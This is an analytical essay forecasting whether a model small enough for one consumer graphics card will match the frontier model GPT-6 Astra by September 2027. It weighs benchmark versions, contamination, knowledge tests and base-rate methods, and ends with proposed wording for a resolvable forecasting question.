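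The errors made the study much less reliable for estimating the size of closed models. Changing only the treatment of negative scores lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion. The flat time trend was much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with adjustments for developer and model family, without the models that defined the levels, and under both scoring rules. It always stayed within 0.004 a month of zero, and that limit is about a third of the trend that the density trend predicts.

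Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the level 5 questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and scored far higher overall, though Sonnet 4 may well know as much. A typical 27B model trails Claude Opus 4.8 (61.9%) by 15 points and GPT-5.5 (82.6%) by 36, and some of the difference between those gaps is probably due to willingness to answer.

The flat trend also doesn't prove that small models can't store more facts. Developers may see little commercial value in teaching them obscure facts such as the founding years of provincial museums, an explanation one reader of the reanalysis suggested for large models. If so, anyone who made it a priority could do better, but this matters little for a forecast of the next year or two unless a developer starts trying.

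### How much search can make up

Search ought to remove most of this gap. Li took most of the harder questions from public databases, so a model that could search those databases should find most of the answers. Li also cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which looking facts up helped models answer questions they couldn't answer from memory. Large models can search too, but having memorized an answer is no advantage when both models find it.

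Longer reasoning added only 2.3 points on average across the 30 models that Li tested with and without it, and it added nothing on level 7.

A model may not recognise when it needs to search. When Google's smaller Gemma models could not answer a question from the three hardest levels, they gave a confident wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time instead of saying that they didn't know. A program can get around this by searching before every factual answer, but this takes extra time and memory. The results also take up some of the model's limited context, and using a public search engine gives up some of the privacy that leads people to run models at home. Searching a copy of Wikipedia on the owner's disk avoids the privacy problem but covers less.

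Search also works best when the question contains something to look up. A coding assistant that doesn't know of a suitable library may write a worse solution from scratch instead of searching for one. No test described here measures how often that happens.

The lookup tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-35B-A3B might eventually help, since they can be kept in main memory. It is still unclear whether they store facts as well as ordinary weights do. Li's data end before either model came out.

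### From 52 to 20 on the Artificial Analysis index

Qwen3.8 27B's drop from 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index to 20 on version 5.0.2 tells us nothing by itself, because the tests became harder for everyone. When version 4.0 replaced its predecessor, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The gap to the frontier on each version is more informative:

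| Version | Qwen3.8 27B | Stronger model | Gap | Qwen3.8 27B as a share of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 52 | Claude Opus 5, ranked first: 63 | 11 | 83% |
| 4.3.2 | 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol, not ranked first: 47 | At least 13 | At most 72% |
| 5.0.2 | 20 | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember: 36 | At least 16 | At most 56% |

The last row understates the gap because its two scores of 36 come from cheap models, and the best models very likely score well above that. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and Artificial Analysis described Muse Ember as the cheapest model to score 36. Artificial Analysis reported both scores on 9 November 2026, a week after Raschka's gallery listed version 5.0 as in use, so they should be comparable with the score of 20, apart from small patches.

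The gap has therefore grown by at least five points, for two reasons that are hard to separate. New frontier models came out between August and November, which would have widened the gap on any test, and the tests also changed. The change in tests had a real but small effect. It alone turned a tie with GPT-5.6 Luna into a three-point deficit, because neither model changed.

Small models have also improved since August. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on the current version, which narrows the gap with the same two models to 11 points.

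Stricter scoring accounts for part of the wider gap. GDP.pdf, one of the new tests, asks questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion. It has about 13 criteria per task. Suppose one model meets each criterion 92% of the time and another 85%, and that the criteria are independent:

0.92¹³ = 34%

0.85¹³ = 12%

A seven-point difference on single criteria becomes a 22-point difference on whole tasks. The first result is close to the actual leading score, 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Other tests in the index have similar rules. AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office software, gives no credit for a task if the model does something the task forbids, and FrontierCode gives none if a code change fails any essential check.

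Such scoring can make a modest difference in ability look large, but it isn't unfair, because a client can't use a contract summary that is 92% correct if the rest contains a serious mistake. The older index is probably the better guide for work that a person checks line by line, and the newer one for work that nobody checks.

### Questions that developers have seen

The version changes also made it harder to train for the test. Private, held-out material made up 20% of the index in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2, and Artificial Analysis planned to raise the share again in version 5. Version 4.2 also dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models already answered nearly every question correctly. Small models tend to catch up on a test like that because the best models' scores can barely rise.

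Contamination can distort the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6. The small model therefore failed twice as often, though people have described it as only about 12% behind. OpenAI audited the test in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

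Contamination therefore raises frontier scores too, and doesn't always favour the small model. The analysis of public and private benchmarks is the better evidence that open-weight models gain more from it, because it found that their lag was almost twice as long on the private ones. Neither result measures contamination in Qwen3.8 27B itself. Its lead over Opus 4.6 on some public tests may be entirely genuine, or may come partly from training on similar problems, and outsiders can't tell which from the scores.

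### Long tasks

Agentic work is where small models improved most in 2026, so it would be wrong to say that they are simply bad at it. Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026) sets Qwen's own results for two generations of the 27B model side by side:

| Test | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 13.3 | 42.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 63.9 | 84.3 |
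| WebArena-Verified (using a browser) | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| JobBench (occupational tasks) | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| HLE (hard questions from many fields) | 24.0 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.8 | 89.2 |

The two models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same design. Qubrid AI attributes the gains to reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Models learn skills rather than facts from these methods, which fits the larger gains on agentic tests, though GPQA Diamond scores had little room to improve.

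In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored less than a point higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' separate index of agentic tests. The score is independent of Qubrid AI, which sells access to the model. On those tests, a model that fits on a gaming card had matched a recent frontier model within three months.

The tests in the newer index are longer and closer to paid work. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated multi-week business projects, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The model can take up to 500 steps per task, has no internet access and must produce finished documents. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the index, as does FrontierCode, in which models make changes to real open-source software.

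The amount of reasoning matters more on these tests than on the older ones. The scores, times and costs for version 5.0.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*:

| Reasoning setting | Version 4.1.1 | Version 5.0.2 | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhigh | 52 | 20 | 27.3 | $3.53 |
| Medium | 44 | 18 | 22.9 | $2.51 |
| Low | – | 16 | 19.1 | $1.91 |
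| Off | 35 | 10 | 12.8 | $4.63 |

With reasoning off, the model loses a third of its score on the old version of the test and half on the new one. This setting also costs the most per task, possibly because the model takes more steps and reprocesses its earlier work at each one. For a home user, the low reasoning setting looks like the best compromise, since it reaches four-fifths of the full score in about two-thirds of the time.

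Artificial Analysis measured hosted copies of the model at 64 tokens per second at the highest setting. In a separate comparison, they took an average of 28.8 minutes per task, against a median of 15.6 minutes for similar models. At the 20 tokens per second that Tom's Hardware got from vLLM on one RTX 5090, the same output would take about an hour and a half. The faster set-ups would take much less time if their makers' figures are accurate.

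Processing input may be a bigger obstacle than generating output. Over the whole index, the model processed 9.87 billion input tokens and generated 128 million, a ratio of about 77 to 1. A hosting company can cache earlier text and charge less to process it again. A gaming card can also reuse its cache, but only while the text fits, and with vLLM one RTX 5090 had room for about 32,000 tokens. Many of these tasks would need different software or a second card.

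The model does much better on short jobs that supply all the information it needs. On ExtractBench, which tests whether a model can pull specified data out of files, it scored 94.7 on short documents and 87.5 on medium-length ones. That is good enough for a lot of routine office work, although the error rate on medium-length documents is more than double the rate on short ones.

### One developer's experience

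Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company and uses these models for paid work, wrote in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (June 2026) that the graphics card he bought for local models had paid for itself within two or three months. He still left most of his programming to Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and said he could not trust the local model to work unsupervised.

Ellis's main complaints were that Qwen got stuck in endless loops and made things up. He found both problems worst when the model was compressed to fit a consumer card. He also doubts that benchmark scores carry over to his own work. SWE-bench Verified uses Python projects, and most Python code does one thing at a time, while his company writes Go systems that do many things at once across several machines.

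Ellis's account is one person's experience, and it predates Qwen3.8 27B by two months. His card is an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation model, so he was not limited to files that fit on a gaming card. His complaint about compression conflicts with Migdał's tests, in which a 4-bit version of the newer model showed no clear loss. Loops may be more common in long sessions than in benchmark tasks, or Ellis may have used a more heavily compressed file. Still, his distinction between useful work and unsupervised work is consistent with the index, where the small model falls furthest behind on tests that require a finished product.

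### Ordinary questions

Most people give language models shorter tasks than a three-week business project. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested small models on about a million single questions. Half were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The paper reports that local models can handle 88.7% of such queries.

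That figure overstates how well an owner with one card would do, though it is still the best argument for small models. The researchers tested more than 20 local models and counted a query as a success if the best of them answered it well, but nobody knows in advance which model that will be. Testing more models also raises the chance that one is right by luck. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer choices per question, the chance that at least one model guesses correctly is 27% with three models and 65% with ten. The larger number of local models probably explains why, as a group, they beat three leading hosted models on three of the four sets of questions.

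Single models did less well:

| Model | Average share of queries answered well |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% |

The study calls a model local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token, whatever its total size. GPT-OSS-120B qualifies, but it needs a computer with up to 128 GB of memory. Of the four models, Qwen3 14B is the largest that fits on a gaming graphics card.

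For the ChatGPT prompts, another language model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a strong open-weight model, and counted a tie as a success. Both answers to an easy request may be good, in which case a tie shows that the small model was adequate, not that it was equally capable. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to pay for a hosted model.

The results are also more than a year old, and today's 27B models are far better than Qwen3 14B. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the share of queries a local model could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. A current model on one gaming card would probably do well on a clear majority of everyday questions. The remaining queries are disproportionately difficult, and they are a large part of what people pay frontier developers for.

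An owner can also use both kinds of model. The study simulated a program that sends each query to a local or a hosted model according to difficulty. Choosing correctly 80% of the time achieved about 80% of the possible savings in energy, computation and cost, without lowering answer quality. This approach would not suit someone who must keep every query private or has no internet connection.

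## What the record implies for forecasting a deadline

### Earlier forecasts and how they fared

People have been forecasting events like this since 2023. The clearest result comes from Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts. Its question *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. It drew 108 forecasters and resolved yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. The final community forecast was 99%, but final forecasts mostly reflect news that is already out.

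The question did not require the model to run on a gaming card, and Llama 3.1-405B is far too large for one. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the first model that fits on one card and beats the original GPT-4 is Phi-4, from 12 December 2024. That was less than three weeks before the deadline, so the outcome of a one-card version of the question might have depended on the exact day the weights became downloadable.

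Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Its page *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained* lists the prices of several related markets in July 2025. Traders gave 84% to a model on an ordinary phone beating GPT-4 by the end of 2026, and 81% to one with GPT-4's performance running on the latest iPhone by January 2026. They gave only 82% to an open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by the end of 2025, although Metaculus had resolved almost the same question yes a year earlier. Small markets can be slow to update, but traders may also have doubted that benchmark scores would be accepted as proof.

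The answers to the phone questions depend mostly on how one measures GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61 on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, against 31 for GPT-4, and at 4 bits it would take up about 2.5 GB. Hunyuan 4B is also relevant to Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?*, which required 70% on MMLU or 35% on GPQA Diamond. In September 2025 traders expected an answer of 1.83 GB. Unless compression cut Hunyuan 4B's score by nearly half, the answer was already at most about 2.5 GB.

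Resolved questions that name a consumer graphics card are hard to find. The nearest substitutes are predictions that individuals made in mid-2026. Ahmad Osman predicted at the AI Engineer World's Fair that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, in late 2027. He called this conservative (AI Engineer, 2026), and it was on the Artificial Analysis index, where Qwen3.8 27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2's release. The forecast still looks bold on obscure facts, where a 27B model trails one of GLM-5.2's size by about 23 points according to Li's formula.

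The Substack writer solresol estimated that gaming cards trail the frontier by 14 to 28 months, with open-weight models taking 4 to 8 months to catch up with closed ones and models that run on a gaming card taking another 10 to 20 to catch up with the open-weight ones. The second stage looks too long. On the ECI, Phi-4 passed Llama 3.1-405B after about 5 months, and Mistral's Magistral Small passed DeepSeek-V3 after 5.5. No small model in the table passed DeepSeek-R1 for 13 months, though one missing from the table may have done so sooner. The writer admits to a history of overly conservative forecasts.

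Saagar Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to run on an ordinary laptop by 2029. Such laptops usually have less memory to spare than a good gaming card, so the lag for cards could be much shorter. His date is for benchmark performance only, and he adds another 6 to 12 months for real work.

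### A smoothed count

Will a model that fits on one consumer graphics card match GPT-6 Astra by 3 September 2027, a year after OpenAI began releasing it? As of early December 2026, nine months remain.

The simplest method counts past cases. If k out of n frontier models had a match within a year, the estimate for the next one is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every share between 0 and 100% as equally likely before any cases come in. That has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so four matches out of four give 83% instead of 100%.

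On the Artificial Analysis index, nine of the eleven record-setting models had a certain or probable match within a year. Counting the two undecided models as failures gives 10/13, or 77%. On LM Arena, one of the four models that were old enough in August 2025 had a match within a year, which gives 2/6, or 33%.

These counts look more solid than they are, because one good small model often matches several frontier models at once. A standard correction for clustered data is

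effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and r says how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The 24 completed lags in the record came from nine small models, so m is about 2.7. If r is 0.5, the 24 lags carry as much information as 13 independent ones. If r is 1, they carry as much as nine. Even the nine come from only three families, which are Microsoft's Phi, Google's Gemma, and Qwen with the models that others built on it.

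Only six small models account for the nine matches on the Artificial Analysis index. Counting each small model once leaves six successes and two failures, which lowers the estimate from 77% to 70% under the rule of succession. This correction matters more for the uncertainty than for the estimate. Frontier models released close together also have overlapping one-year windows, so half a year without a good small release would leave several unmatched at once.

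### A survival curve

The count leaves out every frontier model less than a year old. A survival curve, a method that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, makes use of them. At each age at which a match occurred, it divides the number of models matched by the number still waiting just before:

S(t) = product of (1 − matched / still waiting), over all match ages up to t

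S(t) is the estimated share still unmatched at age t. A censored model counts among those waiting until the age at which its data stop. This is the curve for the Artificial Analysis index, from Epoch AI's data up to August 2025:

| Age at match | Frontier models matched | Still waiting just before | Share unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 months | Claude 2.1 | 7 | 86% |
| 5.7 months | o1-mini | 6 | 71% |
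| 7.8 months | o1 | 4 | 54% |
| 8.3 months | GPT-4o | 3 | 36% |
| 9.4 months | Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 0% |

The number of models still waiting for a match drops by two between the second and third rows, because o1-mini was matched and o3-mini was only 6.2 months old when the data ended. Four other models dropped out before the first match, so they don't affect the curve.

I would treat the curve only as support for a high base rate. Taken literally, it implies that a match within ten months is certain, but its last step is based on two models, both released before reasoning models existed.

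For a model that has already waited, the formula becomes

p = 1 − S(12) / S(age now)

No model in the table had a match before its fifth month, so S(3) is 100% and Astra's three months without one are no evidence against a match by the deadline. From early February 2027, when Astra passes the age of the earliest match in the table, a continued lack of a match would start to be evidence against it.

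On LM Arena, the first match came at 9.2 months, after observation of all three censored models had ended. The curve therefore depends only on the five completed cases, and gives a 40% chance of a match by month 12 and an 80% chance by month 13. Extending the deadline from 12 to 13 months would change the forecast more than any choice of method.

### A trend with a spread

Neither method so far knows anything about Astra or about today's small models. A trend forecast does. It estimates the expected lag, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for how far the actual lag could stray from it:

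p = Φ((12 − μ) / σ)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If the expected lag is exactly 12 months, p is 50%.

The ECI suits this method better than the Artificial Analysis index because Epoch AI puts all models on one scale. The ECI's frontier trend is at 165.3 on 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record-setting model. The first assumption is that Astra's score falls on this trend.

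The second assumption concerns Qwen3.8 27B, which has no ECI score in Epoch AI's table. Willison's comparison puts it within a point of GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.2 and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. A commenter in the forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* adds DeepSeek V4 Flash, also at 52. Those four models average 154.4 on the ECI. The successive records for one-card models are then:

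| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B) | February 2026 | 144.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 154.4 (estimated) |

A straight line through these values rises 13.4 points a year, slightly less than the frontier's 14, and reaches 165.3 in late August 2027, so μ is 11.7 months.

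For the spread, the six scores scatter around the line by about 2.3 points, and extrapolating a year past the last of them raises the uncertainty to about 3.9. Epoch AI's interval for Astra adds 2.7. The two combine as √(3.9² + 2.7²), or 4.7 points, which takes small models about 4.2 months to gain. So

p = Φ((12 − 11.7) / 4.2) = 53%

This forecast is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the one estimated score, Qwen3.8 27B's. Without that model, the line rises by 11 points a year, the expected lag is 17.5 months and the chance is 7%. If the forecast instead starts from Qwen3.8 27B's own score, about three points above the line, the expected lag is 9 months and the chance is 75%. The table also lacks several strong 32B models from 2025. Including them would raise the early part of the line and make it less steep.

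The 7% estimate deserves little weight because it leaves out the best small model of the summer. The 75% estimate depends on the assumption that Qwen3.8 27B did not benefit from luck or an unusually good fit with the index. Before any adjustment, 55% seems a fair estimate for the ECI. It is slightly above the trend result because the count and the curve both support a higher figure.

### The same question on other measures

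Astra's rating from human votes also has to be estimated from a trend. GPT-5 had 1,461 points on LM Arena in August 2025, and the frontier was gaining 80 points a year, which puts Astra at about 1,547. The best small model had 1,382. If small models also gain 80 points a year, they reach Astra's level after 11.6 months. At the 125 points a year that Epoch AI measured for them, they would have caught up in November 2026. That is hard to believe, given how far they trail on other current tests.

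The five completed lags on LM Arena have a standard deviation of 2.6 months, but these trends are 16 months old, so it is safer to assume 5 months. That gives a probability of 53%, compared with 40% from the curve and 33% from the count. About 40% seems right, given that small models have usually taken longer to catch up in LM Arena votes than on the tests.

For obscure facts, my estimate is 1%. By Li's formula, a 40B model answers about 50% of his questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 82.6%, a gap of about 33 points. I assume Astra knows at least as much as GPT-5.5. The top of Li's interval for progress at a fixed size is 4 points a year. The 1% is mainly for the chance that Astra refuses many of the questions and so scores far below what it knows.

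The scoring rule also matters, because a small model can learn to admit ignorance without storing more facts, which makes a score that penalises wrong answers easier to match than accuracy alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra improved on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, mainly by lowering its hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it doesn't know.

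Long tasks fall in between. The current Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.2, consists largely of them, and the best small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, scores 25. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra 57. It also mentions a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the score is recent and presumably comes from version 5. The gap is then 32 points with nine months left, and the forecast depends on the pace:

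| Assumed pace of small models | Basis | Reaches 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points a year | Qwen3.8 27B to Qwen4-35B-A3B, on version 5.0.2 | November 2028 |
| Doubling every 10.7 months | Best models for a laptop, 2024 to 2026 | Late December 2027 |
| 42 points a year | Qwen3.6 27B to Qwen3.8 27B, on version 4.1.1 | Early September 2027 |

The middle row comes from Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. It makes small models look better than they are, because the best laptop model in that study, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters. In the last row, even if small models repeated the progress of their best recent four months twice, they would miss the deadline by a few days. A dense Qwen4 model might do better than the mixture-of-experts one, so the chance of meeting the deadline isn't negligible, but about 15% seems generous enough.

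A single long-task test can be much easier to match than the whole index. On AutomationBench-AA, Astra leads with 69%, but the open-weight GLM-5.3 scores 62%, two points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 therefore already has a good teacher model for that kind of work.

### Adjusting for changed conditions

Over the years this record covers, the best gaming card gained memory and Alibaba published a series of strong small models. A forecaster needs to consider whether the next nine months will be similar, without lowering the forecast for anything the trend already reflects.

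Accounting for card memory lowers the count slightly, because the larger card of January 2025 shortened some of the older lags and no similar increase in memory is in sight. It hardly affects the trend, because the ECI line runs from a 15B model to a 27B one and both fit on a 24 GB card. I would therefore not lower the 55%. I would reconsider if models of 35B to 40B set a run of new records, because those do depend on the larger card.

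Open releases need an explicit allowance. If q is the chance that Alibaba stops publishing its best small models before one of them matches Astra, then

p = (1 − q) × p(if it continues) + q × p(if it stops)

The probability is 55% if Alibaba continues releasing open weights and 25% if it stops. With a 10% chance that it stops (q), the overall probability (p) is 52%. The 10% is a judgement based on Meta's turn to closed models, which raises q, and Alibaba's release of Qwen4-35B-A3B under a permissive licence this month, which lowers it. If Alibaba kept a dense Qwen4 model private, q should rise to a third or more, and p would fall to about 45%.

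The 25% depends on other developers, including some new ones. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small and promised to release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling-Small scores 150.2 on the ECI, higher than the larger Inkling. It may be too large for a gaming card, but it shows that Alibaba isn't the only company that can make a smaller model competitive.

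Access to teacher models looks secure, but the available ones are not yet good enough. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, so a newcomer doesn't need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic. In August, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and its 27B relative scored 52. The gap was also six points on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 40, the 27B model 34 and Astra 53. If that gap persists, Alibaba needs a teacher that scores 59, or 19 points more than Qwen3.8-Max, for a 27B model to match Astra.

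That is a lot, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen3.8-Max had itself gained 11 points over Qwen3.7-Max in eleven weeks. The trend already reflects student models trained from teachers that improved at about this rate, so no further adjustment seems justified yet. At the usual lag of four to six months, the first open-weight model to match Astra, whatever its size, should appear between January and March 2027. If none has appeared by May, a model that runs on one card is unlikely to match Astra by September.

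The pace of frontier progress has little effect on the forecast, because Astra's weights are fixed and later models don't change the target. Faster progress would help slightly by providing better teacher models. Astra's distance above the trend at release matters more. Each extra ECI point adds about 0.9 months to the lag, so a score two points above the trend would mean a lag of 13.5 months and a 36% chance of meeting the deadline. People tend to write forecasting questions about models that impressed them, and those are more often above the trend than below it. Subtracting another 5 percentage points from the overall estimate for this leaves 47%, which should be read only as "slightly less likely than not".

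| Measure | Count | Survival curve | Trend | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 70–77%* | Close to 100%* | 53% | 47% |
| LM Arena | 33% | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| Artificial Analysis index 5.0.2 | – | – | Misses at all three paces | 15% |
| Obscure facts, without search | – | – | Close to 0% | 1% |

The starred figures come from the record on older versions of the Artificial Analysis index, because too few models that run on one card have ECI scores to allow a separate count.

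The same-work reading has no dedicated test, but adding Pateder's extra 6 to 12 months to the expected lag on the ECI gives a rough estimate. The lag rises from 11.7 months to between 18 and 24, and the chance of a match by the deadline falls to 9% or less.

### What a resolvable question has to say

Estimates for the same two models and the same date range from 1% to 47%, depending mostly on how the question is worded. The version of the test needs the most care, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, the day after Astra's release, and to version 4.3 soon after. In the forum thread *This is really a great achievement*, one commenter proposed that the company commit to a fixed schedule of updates, so that nobody could suspect it of changing the tests in response to a result. Until it does, a forecast for a question that names only "the Artificial Analysis index"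 depends partly on tests that don't exist yet.

Naming one version also creates a problem, because Artificial Analysis already marks Astra as deprecated and may never score it on the version used for small models in 2027. The question should therefore name a fallback measure, such as the ECI table on a stated date.

The forecast also has to specify the exact model and reasoning setting. "GPT-6 Astra" could mean the September model or GPT-6.2 Astra, at any of several reasoning settings. Even versions with the same name can score differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and the version dated 13 August scored 53.

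A rule for near ties helps avoid arguments, since one-point differences have decided several past cases. The Manifold market on GPT-3.5 was to be resolved on the headline figure, ignoring statistical uncertainty unless the error was extremely large. That rule is crude, but everyone knows in advance how it will be applied. The same market allowed quantisation and step-by-step reasoning, excluded models fine-tuned directly on the test, and used file size as the memory needed unless someone measured less. File size would be too lenient for a question about one card, because it leaves out the cache and overhead.

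"Consumer hardware" is too vague a term for a forecasting question because it covers the laptop that runs the 284-billion-parameter model. The question should specify the graphics card, whether any weights may sit in main memory, and whether a lookup table like the one in Qwen4-35B-A3B may be stored outside the card.

A minimum number of tokens per second is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of speed for a model that reasons for half an hour. Timing a whole job would be better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that a laptop with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, running Qwen3.8 27B, finished a set of agentic tasks in 18.7 minutes on its AA-AgentPerf-Local benchmark.

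The comparison is fair only if both models use the same tools. solresol cites a Metaculus analysis of a forecasting tournament for bots, in which good scaffolding (the prompts and programs around a model) was worth about nine months of model progress. If a question let the small model use an elaborate scaffold and compared it with Astra's published score, the scaffold would make up for most of the year between the two models.

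Finally, somebody has to run the test, which is slow on the card itself. Qwen3.8 27B generated 128 million tokens on the whole index. At the 20 tokens per second that Tom's Hardware measured with vLLM on one RTX 5090, that would take 74 days, not counting the time to read the input. Running several tasks at once would help, if the card had enough memory for their caches. A practical compromise is to accept an independent score for a hosted copy and require a less demanding independent check, like Migdał's, that the compressed file performs about as well.

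Put together, the question might read as follows:

> Before 3 September 2027, will an open-weight model score at least as high as GPT-6 Astra (max, September 2026 release) on version 5.0.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index? If Artificial Analysis has not scored both models on that version, the question will be resolved using the ECI table published closest to the deadline. The open-weight model must run on one 32 GB RTX 5090, at any precision, with a context of at least 64,000 tokens and an output speed of at least 20 tokens per second. The KV cache and all weights except lookup tables must be in VRAM. Both models must use the same tools and scaffold. A hosted model's score counts if an independent test finds that the version that runs on the card scores no more than two points lower on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

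The estimates above imply a probability of about 15% for this version, or somewhat more to allow for the chance that the fallback is used to decide it. Swapping the two measures would roughly triple the probability, even though the models would be the same.
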